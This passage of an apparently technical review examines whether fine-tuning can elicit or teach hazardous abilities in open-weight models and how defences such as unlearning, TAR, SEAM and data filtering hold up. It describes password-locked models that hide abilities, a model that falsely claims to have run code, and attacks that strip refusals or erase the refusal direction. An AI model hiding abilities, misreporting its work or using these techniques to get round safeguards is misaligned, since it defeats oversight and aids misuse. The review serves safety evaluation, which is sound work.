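The logistic pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason at length. The parameter counts are upper bounds on the minimum, since choosing the parameters better than at random might reduce the number needed. The result helps distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one, but it doesn't directly show how much data or compute either takes. An attacker has no reason to train only 100 parameters, and one who did would still need training examples and have to run the whole model on them.

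### Hidden behaviours

Auditors can use the same idea to look for bad behaviour that a model shows only in rare situations. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small, random part of its parameters. They expect a model that already has the behaviour to pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. Their measure is a ratio:

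R = score after training a fraction of the parameters / score after training all of them

If full training produces a behaviour score of 75 and limited training produces 48, R is 0.64.

That was the value for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, when the researchers trained 5 per cent of the parameters in a LoRA adapter. The behaviour was falsely claiming to have run code. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make this model do so, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. R was 0.00 for those two control behaviours. When the researchers trained all the adapter's parameters, the difference disappeared because the model learned whatever the examples contained.

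The other natural case was Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. It learned to do this when Kane and colleagues trained a smaller share of its parameters than it needed to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. In that comparison, 5 per cent was enough, but when they compared Gemma with two other models, they put the share it needed at 15 to 25 per cent. The useful range also depends on the behaviour. One model, in which they had planted a habit of leaving tasks unfinished, hardly learned to do so when they trained only 5 per cent of its parameters. An auditor who tries only one percentage could therefore miss a behaviour.

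Kane and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. They haven't established how often it raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour, and haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. An auditor must already suspect a behaviour to collect examples of it, and it is unclear how closely the examples have to match it. Even a positive result doesn't show which situations trigger the behaviour.

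The method also measures tendencies, so it can't support the ability claim. Qwen can write an angry reply or recommend a drug, and full training made it do both. An R of 0.00 means only that the small amount of training didn't make Qwen more inclined to do either. A developer who wants to show that a model can't design a weapon needs to test whether the model's designs would work.

### Planted and natural abilities

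The most striking results, such as recovering an ability with a single demonstration, come from abilities that researchers hid themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why naturally hidden abilities might be harder to bring out. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule about when to do well, whereas a real model's performance may depend on its situation in much more complicated ways. In most of their experiments, they had also specially trained the strong behaviour before hiding it, so it may have been unusually easy to recover.

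In a toy model with 18 million parameters, Greenblatt and colleagues also found that a lock present from the start took two to four times as much data to undo as one added after training, though the total was still small. Taylor and colleagues add that their models underperformed automatically. A model that underperformed in pursuit of a goal might adapt to attempts at elicitation, although an auditor could catch it more easily if it had to reason about this in words.

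Natural abilities could also be easier to bring out, because nobody has trained an ordinary pretrained model to hide them. Donoway and colleagues measured recovery from the pretrained model itself, and their results suggest that very little change to the model can bring out a great deal of ability.

The uncertainty hardly matters to an attacker. If a natural ability took a hundred times as many demonstrations as a locked one, the attacker would need 100 worked answers instead of one. Yang and colleagues used a dataset of that size to remove refusals in 2023.

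It matters much more to a developer, who wants to infer from a failed attempt that the ability is absent. A tester who fine-tunes on good demonstrations and sees no improvement has reason to think the model isn't hiding the ability the way a password-locked model does. But experiments with planted abilities can't measure how often natural ones stay hidden after the same fine-tuning. The inference also depends on having good demonstrations of the hazardous task, and once a model's hidden ability might exceed that of human experts, nobody may be able to write them.

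## Teaching an ability the model lacks

If a model has no latent dangerous ability, an attacker has to teach it one. Developers want this to be hard, and a well-known view of fine-tuning, the superficial alignment hypothesis, implies that it is nearly impossible. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If this were strictly true, a developer who had ruled out latent abilities would also have established the ability claim.

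### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. People compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of commercial systems. In 43 per cent of cases, they rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better. The figure was 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model also did better than the same Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

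These comparisons measure how much people like an answer, which can be a poor guide to ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On new problems, the copy trained on mathematics got 46.5 per cent right and the other 14.7 per cent. But when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using the original study's instructions, it gave far more weight to a chatty style than to accuracy, preferring the less accurate copy's answers 84 per cent of the time and the more accurate copy's less than 1 per cent.

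Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the models' mistakes. Errors of format had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands. Accuracy followed a power law:

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

Here D is the number of examples, and b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. A model that scored 20 per cent after 100 examples would then score 32 per cent after 1,000 and 50 per cent after 10,000.

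They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. But the power law alone doesn't establish this, because an ability can be latent and still need many examples to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover performance on multiple-choice questions that they could already answer.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* defends the more careful claim that a pretrained model greatly reduces the information needed to do many complex tasks well. This claim allows for the last few points of accuracy taking a lot of data. In one experiment, 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) were enough to raise the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72 per cent on the same kind of school mathematics. No pretrained model in the study had scored above 30 per cent without such help. Because so little information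 was added, most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights.

How much of the change is superficial also depends on what the training is for. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts a change as superficial if adjusting only the model's output layer can reproduce it. By this measure, superficial changes make up a significant part of what developers' later training does, especially for safety and avoiding toxic language, but not all of it. This fits the evidence that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer. *Operationalising* argues that a model can have knowledge that isn't so close to the output, so the measure probably understates how much training merely brings out what the model already knows.

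### Facts the model has never seen

Recent news is a better test of whether fine-tuning can teach a model something new than school mathematics, which is common in any large pretraining dataset. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 events from after March 2023, when the pretraining data of Llama-3 8B ended, and wrote two questions about each. The direct question asked for a fact, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The two-step question asked for something that depends on that fact, such as who the artist's father is.

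They fine-tuned two models on the direct questions, with the event and the answer as the response. One was the base model, and the other had already been fine-tuned on multi-step questions that contained no recent news. There were 100 events, so each figure is both the number of correct answers and the percentage.

| Starting model | Direct questions, before and after | Two-step questions, before and after |
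|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 → 65 | 12 → 37 |
| Model trained on multi-step questions | 32 → 81 | 27 → 55 |

Both models learned facts that pretraining could not have given them, so the strict form of the hypothesis is false. But they learned these facts poorly. The base model couldn't answer a third of the direct questions, even though it had been trained on those same questions and their answers. It was able to use the new facts in a further step even less often.

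Raghavendra and colleagues say that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. Their fine-tuning results support this only weakly, since the two models gained 25 and 28 points on the two-step questions, and most of the final difference was there at the start. The benefit was much clearer when the researchers put the event into the prompt. The base model then answered 34 two-step questions, and the model trained in reasoning answered 71.

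The form of the training text also mattered. After training on the events as plain text, the base model answered only 35 direct questions, compared with 65 after training on questions and answers. It answered 16 two-step questions, hardly more than before training. An attacker can't train a model on a few pages of a manual and expect it to apply them, and may have to turn each fact into questions and answers. The experiment used only one question per event, so it doesn't show how many rewordings a model would need to recall a fact reliably.

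Teaching a model new facts can also make it less reliable. In a 2024 study that Raghavendra and colleagues cite, Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts that agree with what they already know, and give more false answers as they learn them. Zhao and colleagues likewise summarise earlier research as showing that forcing knowledge into a model during fine-tuning disrupts its consistency. In the news experiment, invented details about the events caused many of the remaining errors. A confident mistake can be worse than no answer for someone who wants instructions for a dangerous procedure, particularly if they lack the expertise to notice it.

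An attacker can often give the model documents to read instead of fine-tuning it on knowledge it lacks. When that knowledge fits in a prompt, the main difficulty is finding it. A developer who tests only fine-tuning may therefore overestimate how much protection a gap in the model's knowledge provides.

### How much LoRA can absorb

Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning until the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. To estimate roughly how far away that limit is for facts, suppose that each trained number can store two bits and that a fact takes up 100 bits. These values are assumptions chosen only to show the scale.

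| Training method for Llama-3.1-8B | Numbers trained | Facts that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA at rank 1 | 3 million | 60,000 |
| LoRA at rank 16 | 48 million | 960,000 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | 160 million |

A hundred news events would take up a tiny fraction of even the smallest of these, so lack of space can't explain the poor results above. LoRA should also have ample room for a few thousand facts. But full fine-tuning has a real advantage for an attacker who wants to add the contents of a specialist library, so a developer who tested only with LoRA could conclude too soon that the model can't learn the subject.

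LoRA's results also depend on which layers receive the added matrices. Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA, which covers all layers, with a version that trained only some of the middle ones. Accuracy on school mathematics was 28 per cent with ordinary LoRA and 37.5 per cent with the middle-layer version. A disappointing result with LoRA may therefore be due to the choice of layers, even when the method has more than enough capacity.

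### What many attempts reveal

Reinforcement learning isolates the problem better because it gives the model no facts or worked answers from outside. Researchers disagree about whether it can produce a new ability or only make the model succeed more often at tasks it can already sometimes do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached this by giving each model many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

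pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2 per cent success rate on a problem fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so its pass@100 is about 87 per cent. A test that allowed only one attempt would have made the problem look out of reach.

Suppose a test has two problems, each of which the base model solves 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the base model 2 per cent. With 100 attempts, the base model reaches 87 per cent, while the trained model cannot exceed 50. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 35 attempts.

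Yue and colleagues found crossings like this in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, continued training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 declined.

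A model with hundreds of attempts could produce the same pattern by luck, reaching the right number through faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass a set of tests. The researchers conclude that the base models could already do the reasoning that the trained models use.

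Even if they are right, fine-tuning can still refute a developer's ability claim. Suppose the claim sets T at 20 per cent for a single attempt. Training that raises the score from 2 to 45 per cent refutes it, whether the ability is new or was there all along. How often the model succeeds also matters in practice. Someone attacking a computer can let a program make 100 attempts and keep the one that works, so he may hardly need the training. But someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to find out that an attempt has failed, so the rise from 2 to 45 per cent gives him most of what he wants.

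### Does longer training go further?

Other researchers soon disputed the result. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged and carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that more training, or tasks in which a model interacts with its surroundings, might produce a different result.

The 2026 evidence on mathematics mostly supports Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares 20 published models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing answers within the length limit and from being right more often on problems that the starting model could also solve. The trained models rarely solved a problem that the starting model had failed eight times. The starting model might have solved some of those problems with more attempts,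 so the true number of newly solvable problems is probably even lower.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports something similar for a small Qwen model. Training corrected its answers to 29 school mathematics problems, but the untrained model had solved all 29 within 64 attempts. A short run mainly taught the model to format its answers correctly. Training for 2,000 steps beyond the apparent plateau improved its reasoning, and accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent when the marking ignored format. But higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the model could solve problems it couldn't solve before.

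Clearer evidence of new ability comes from problems that researchers built to test for it. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. By the usual statistical rule, zero successes in 1,024 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent on any one problem, but the average rate across all 32 is very unlikely to have been above 0.01 per cent.

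*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) shows how this could happen. The researchers trained a model on puzzles in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, but left out every puzzle that needed one particular pattern of operations. The model still learned to use the pattern, first in short puzzles and then as part of longer ones. Before training, it could write the pattern down but very rarely did so where it was needed.

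When a task has many steps, a model may complete it so rarely that it seems to lack the ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 30 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts, and has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding even once in 1,024 attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate at each step to 90 per cent, the model completes the ten-step task 35 per cent of the time, and almost certainly succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. For anyone who needs the whole task done, this ability is new, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

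This also helps explain why results differ for agents, which are models that use tools over many rounds. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds per attempt. On tasks that required combining steps, the trained agent's lead over the base model grew as both got more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found for single answers. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also finds that the trained model stays ahead. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained to search for information did better after three rounds of training with its best of two attempts than the original model did with its best of 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original could never have succeeded, but many users would make fewer.

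The distinction between single answers and long tasks doesn't fully explain the difference. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that writes formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, the version before reinforcement learning solved 85.7 per cent of the problems, while the trained version solved 96.3 per cent. The trained version solved 33 problems that the earlier one did not, and failed one that the earlier one solved. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. The training objective can matter too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that solved three problems that neither the base model nor a standard method could solve.

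These results make it unsafe to treat the base model's pass@k as a ceiling. It is a fair guide for ordinary mathematics problems but can fail badly when a task has many steps and a program can check the result. Long training is most likely to add a new ability when the model can practise on easier versions of the task.

### Learning from a stronger model

Reinforcement learning stalls if the model never succeeds, because the most common methods compare attempts at the same problem with each other. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the rule, which (apart from a small technical constant) is

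advantage = (reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the spread is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the program learns nothing from the problem, and more failed attempts would not change that.

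Cai and colleagues got past this obstacle by using a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they added 20 solutions near the limit of what the model could do, then returned to reinforcement learning. Five models had failed a total of 538 problems within 256 attempts. After the training, they solved 226 of these but failed 38 they could solve before. Without the teacher's solutions, reinforcement learning slightly lowered average performance at 256 attempts.

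The size of the improvement is doubtful because some of the starting scores were strangely low. A DeepSeek model built for reasoning solved only 17 per cent of one set of competition problems in 256 attempts, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary Qwen base model. Some feature of the test, perhaps its limit on answer length, may have kept the model from showing abilities that the training then brought out.

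Learning from a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, has a better record than learning from trial and error. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model, however many attempts the models were given. They regard this as a real expansion of ability, unlike the gains from reinforcement learning. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that training a smaller model on a larger one's solutions worked at least as well as prolonged reinforcement learning on the smaller model itself. An attacker using distillation therefore only has to train on solutions that someone else's model has already found.

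The same applies to dangerous subjects. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues) found that training an open model on a stronger model's harmless-looking outputs can raise its hazardous ability. An ability claim about an open-weight model can therefore become false when a better teacher is released, even if the open-weight model and the attacker's budget stay the same.

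### What a budget can buy

With about a few hundred dollars, an attacker can bring out latent abilities and teach the model a modest number of facts he already knows. The news experiment, which used one question and answer per fact, had patchy results. The ability claim can still hold against such an attacker if the model lacks a large body of knowledge or skill in a long task. It is much weaker if the model lacks only a few details, since the attacker can supply those in a prompt. Narrow reasoning skills are also a risk, because the puzzle experiments used models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, which are cheap to train.

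A moderate budget, from thousands to a few hundred thousand dollars, pays for thousands of worked solutions or for weeks of reinforcement learning, such as the extra run on Olmo 3. Models have improved at reasoning after training on thousands of examples or for thousands of further steps, and agents have gained abilities at long practical tasks in a few rounds of training. A low score on such tasks at release is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with this budget could not train the model to do them.

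How well an attacker can teach a model a missing ability depends largely on how easily the attacker can check success. A program can check within seconds whether an attempt to break into a practice computer has worked, so reinforcement learning is well suited to teaching hacking. Checking whether a new laboratory procedure works requires someone to carry it out, so for biological and chemical weapons the attacker has to rely more on documents, demonstrations and stronger models. A developer who has kept such material out of pretraining has more reason to expect the ability claim to hold for these weapons, at least while no capable teacher is available.

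Developers can get an early warning by measuring pass@k before release. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally have a higher one afterwards, and suggests using it to predict whether the training will help. If a model scores 3 per cent on one attempt but 60 per cent on 256, training has successes to strengthen, and a threshold of 20 per cent leaves too little margin above the 3 per cent score. On ordinary problems, pass@k may overestimate what training can achieve, since Yue and colleagues' trained models scored more than 40 points lower on one attempt than their base model did on 256. On long tasks with tools it may underestimate this, so a developer would also have to run the training.

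As the budget approaches the cost of pretraining, the attacker can train on whole libraries of text, update every weight and run reinforcement learning for months. The released model's low score is then almost no evidence of what the attacker could achieve.

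## Building models that resist harmful fine-tuning

A low test score is weak evidence about what an attacker could train a model to do, so some developers have tried to build models that are hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Researchers have tried deleting hazardous knowledge from a finished model, training the model so that later fine-tuning fails, and leaving hazardous text out of pretraining.

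### Deleting knowledge after pretraining

Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. It appeals to developers because they don't have to repeat pretraining on cleaner data. One method reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text to make that text less probable, while training normally on other text to preserve the model's other capabilities. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Developers can also train the model on wrong answers.

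After this treatment, the model usually does worse on questions about the unwanted subject. But as with Jain and colleagues' story-writing models, a low score doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge or just isn't using it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to tell the two apart. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if, apart from random variation, the weights would have come out the same had the right answer been 1949. In symbols,

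I(U(θ); Y) = 0

θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, the number of bits the weights contain about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They collect unrelated facts, such as the dates of different events, and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they fine-tune it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, so if retraining on the first date also brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

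This reasoning fails if some of the facts can be inferred from the others. To check this, the researchers invented names and birth years, then took a model that had never been trained on any of them and retrained it on four fifths. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the remaining fifth, where guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so learning some of the facts helped very little with the others.

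They applied the three methods mainly to Llama 3 8B, using facts the model had learned in pretraining, including facts about hazardous biology and hacking. Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

After retraining on 628 facts, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method. But a model that knows nothing would still have a recovery rate above zero, because it can guess. For example, if the original model scores 70 per cent, a model that has lost everything scores 25 per cent and has a recovery rate of 36 per cent. A model that scores 62 per cent has a recovery rate of 89 per cent. It has regained 37 of the 45 points that separate the original model from guessing, or 82 per cent, so unlearning would have removed less than a fifth of the knowledge.

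More forceful unlearning didn't solve the problem. The researchers strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25 per cent, and retraining still brought back much of what it was supposed to forget. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about six methods, which tend either to leave knowledge that emphasising keywords can revive or to destroy a great deal else.

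The results were different for facts that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. When they taught a model the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent, so most of that knowledge seemed to be gone. Studies that plant facts in a model and then delete them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is for knowledge from pretraining, which is the knowledge a developer needs to remove.

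A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge survived, but a low rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill improves the rest. The test can therefore refute a developer's statement that the model no longer knows certain facts, but it can't establish the ability claim.

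### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model according to how it behaves now. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adjusts it according to how it would behave after an attack. The researchers first applied a form of unlearning to Llama-3-8B. They then trained the model using two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, a program plays the attacker and fine-tunes the current model for up to 64 steps.
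2. In the outer loop, the program measures how far the attack got, returns to the weights from before the attack, and changes them so that the same attack would achieve less. It also penalises changes to the model's handling of harmless text.

The program repeats this 750 times. With M for the model and p for an attack, the training tries to minimise

λ × average over sampled attacks of hazard(p(M)) + damage to M's ordinary abilities

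where λ sets how much resistance matters compared with usefulness. This is close to the ability claim, but the claim covers every procedure within the budget, whereas the formula averages over attacks the developers thought to include.

The results depended heavily on how the program measured "hazard". When the researchers rewarded high error on hazardous text after the attack, the model learned to make the error enormous for the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty worked better. The model then spread its predictions over all possible next tokens even after the attack, which kept the attacker's error high throughout the simulated run.

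They tested the result against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them lasting 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons and hacking, with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks, on average | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
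| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The same attacks raised the biosecurity score of a model treated with RMU from 31.2 back to 64.9 per cent, so TAR was a large improvement. But TAR lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which few companies would accept in a commercial product. A version that protects refusals was much less effective. After attacks, the model still gave harmful answers in 63.9 per cent of attempts to get them, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

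The averages could also hide a few successful attacks, which matter most for the ability claim. If 22 attacks left the model at 28 per cent and four fully restored it to 70.5, the average would be about 35 per cent, and the claim would be false. TAR's developers report that its resistance varied against LoRA-style attacks and against some training settings unlike those used in its training. In an earlier version, one kind of attack raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7 per cent. After they added a short form of that attack to the inner loop, the same kind of attack reached only 29.7 per cent. Developers can therefore repair a weakness they know about, but only before they release the weights.

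### Repeating the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and an older defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. The tests mostly used the kinds of attack that the defences were claimed to withstand.

For RepNoise, the researchers reran the original test with the same model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the order of the training examples. The original test used a fixed order, so it gave the same result every time. They ran the attack five times with different random orders and found that the change in order alone could defeat either defence. Results also changed drastically when they used another implementation of the same training, altered its settings slightly, or worded the test prompts a little differently.

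RepNoise's developers had seen signs of this fragility. *Representation Noising* (2024) reports in an appendix that the defence survived three passes through the attacker's data with one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) but failed after one pass with another seed. The appendix also describes a stronger attack that defeated the defence, a result the developers left out of the main results section.

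According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers originally claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. When the developers investigated the new results, they found that a software bug had been overriding the random seeds, so they had tested the defence only on data orderings already used in its training. After they fixed the bug, resistance varied between runs at 1,000 steps, and in the current version of the paper they claim consistent resistance at 500. They also found that the supposedly harmless data they had used to preserve the model's abilities contained a significant amount of the material they wanted it to forget, which had left it vulnerable to certain prompts. They cleaned the data and trained new models.

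The claim fell from 5,000 steps to 500 without a clever new attack. An attacker who fails once can shuffle the data and try again, so a defence that survives four runs out of five has in practice failed. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state narrower claims, as safe makers do. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating covers only that time and those methods, and doesn't promise that the safe is impossible to open.

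### Attacks that skip the training

TAR's inner loop simulates fine-tuning, but an attacker with the weights doesn't have to fine-tune. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defences by erasing the refusal direction from the weights, and by supplying the first words of the model's answer. One defence was the version of TAR that protects refusals. The other was SEAM, which arranges the weights so that fine-tuning the model towards harmful answers also reduces its general competence, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

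Erasing a direction involves no such steps, so it doesn't trigger the trap. An 8-billion-parameter Llama with SEAM gave harmful answers to 2 per cent of one set of harmful requests before the edit and 73 per cent after it. The rate rose from 13 to 85 per cent for the same model without any added defence, and from 5 to 26 per cent with TAR. TAR's advantage was smaller on another set, where the edit raised the rate from 4 to 62 per cent. Supplying the first words had only a modest effect on models of this size.

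These percentages somewhat overstate an attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any version answered it. With a single version chosen at random, the success rate against SEAM on the first set was only 4 per cent. It rose to 58 per cent when they tested all the versions on a separate set of requests and used the one that did best. An attacker can do this too, and has to do it only once. Against TAR, a single version chosen this way succeeded on only 6 per cent of requests.

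The explanation goes back to the difference between willingness and ability. Kuo and colleagues argue that pretrained models already contain much harmful knowledge, and that both defences suppress its use without removing it. If a model already has the knowledge an attacker wants, preventing it from learning more is little help. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which examines three models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, also argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

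Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning, which adds the erasure of the refusal direction to the attacks that a model is trained to resist. Developers can combine it with TAR or SEAM. The method reduced the success of the two attacks, alone or together, by 10 to 20 per cent. Even if that meant 20 percentage points, the edited SEAM model would still answer more than half of the harmful requests in the first set. The method has the same limitation as TAR, because it adds one more known attack to the training and leaves the knowledge in place.

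### Leaving the text out of pretraining

A model that has never been trained on text about a subject has no knowledge of it to suppress. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how long such ignorance lasts under attack. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of them filtered out material related to biological weapons.

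The collection contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter can use only a little computing on each. A program first looks for words from a list of technical terms. About 92 per cent of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged, so they go straight into the training data. In the two-stage version, a small language model then classifies the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. This was less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, and would cost roughly $5,800 at the rate of $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3.

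The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every suspicious document, including many harmless ones, but O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology. They also had to fix the test of hazardous knowledge, because a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the standard multiple-choice questions right. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model doesn't see the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

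O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this better than any model that relied on a defence added after pretraining. The researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over those defences, and say that several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier defences.

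Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own activations on harmful material, offers the clearest comparison with filtering. The two worked about equally well before any tampering. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of the hazardous subject. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, as it can refusals, but the filtered models have no hidden knowledge for it to restore.

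Filtering was less effective against direct manipulation of a model's activations, which worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions. But this attack failed on the harder version of the test, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect it taught the model tricks for choosing among options rather than biology.

The researchers also added false documents about the subject, written by another AI model, to the training data so that the filtered models would learn errors instead of facts. This often raised the models' scores. They guess that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test. The result is a reason for caution about using misinformation in training data as a safeguard.

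### Which subjects a filter can cover

A filter works only if hazardous text can be separated from useful text. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering can keep a model durably ignorant of whole fields of science or engineering. It hasn't had lasting effects on simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, or on some niche scientific topics. Filtering can therefore defend the ability claim but not the refusal claim. It is unclear whether it can help with hacking, because people who defend computer systems need much the same knowledge as people who attack them.

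Casper and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. So a developer can't assume that a model lacks an ability just because someone filtered its training data. Companies rarely publish how much text they removed or how they chose it, which makes it hard to tell why only some filters work.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak by commercial standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50 per cent on the standard test of hazardous knowledge, and used the rest of their computing budget for the filters. A more capable model might learn this material from the few documents a filter misses, or work some of it out from ordinary biology. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

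### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous knowledge supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well because they had learned from the rest of their pretraining data how to read a scientific text and use what it contained. Filtering out a single subject would not remove that ability.

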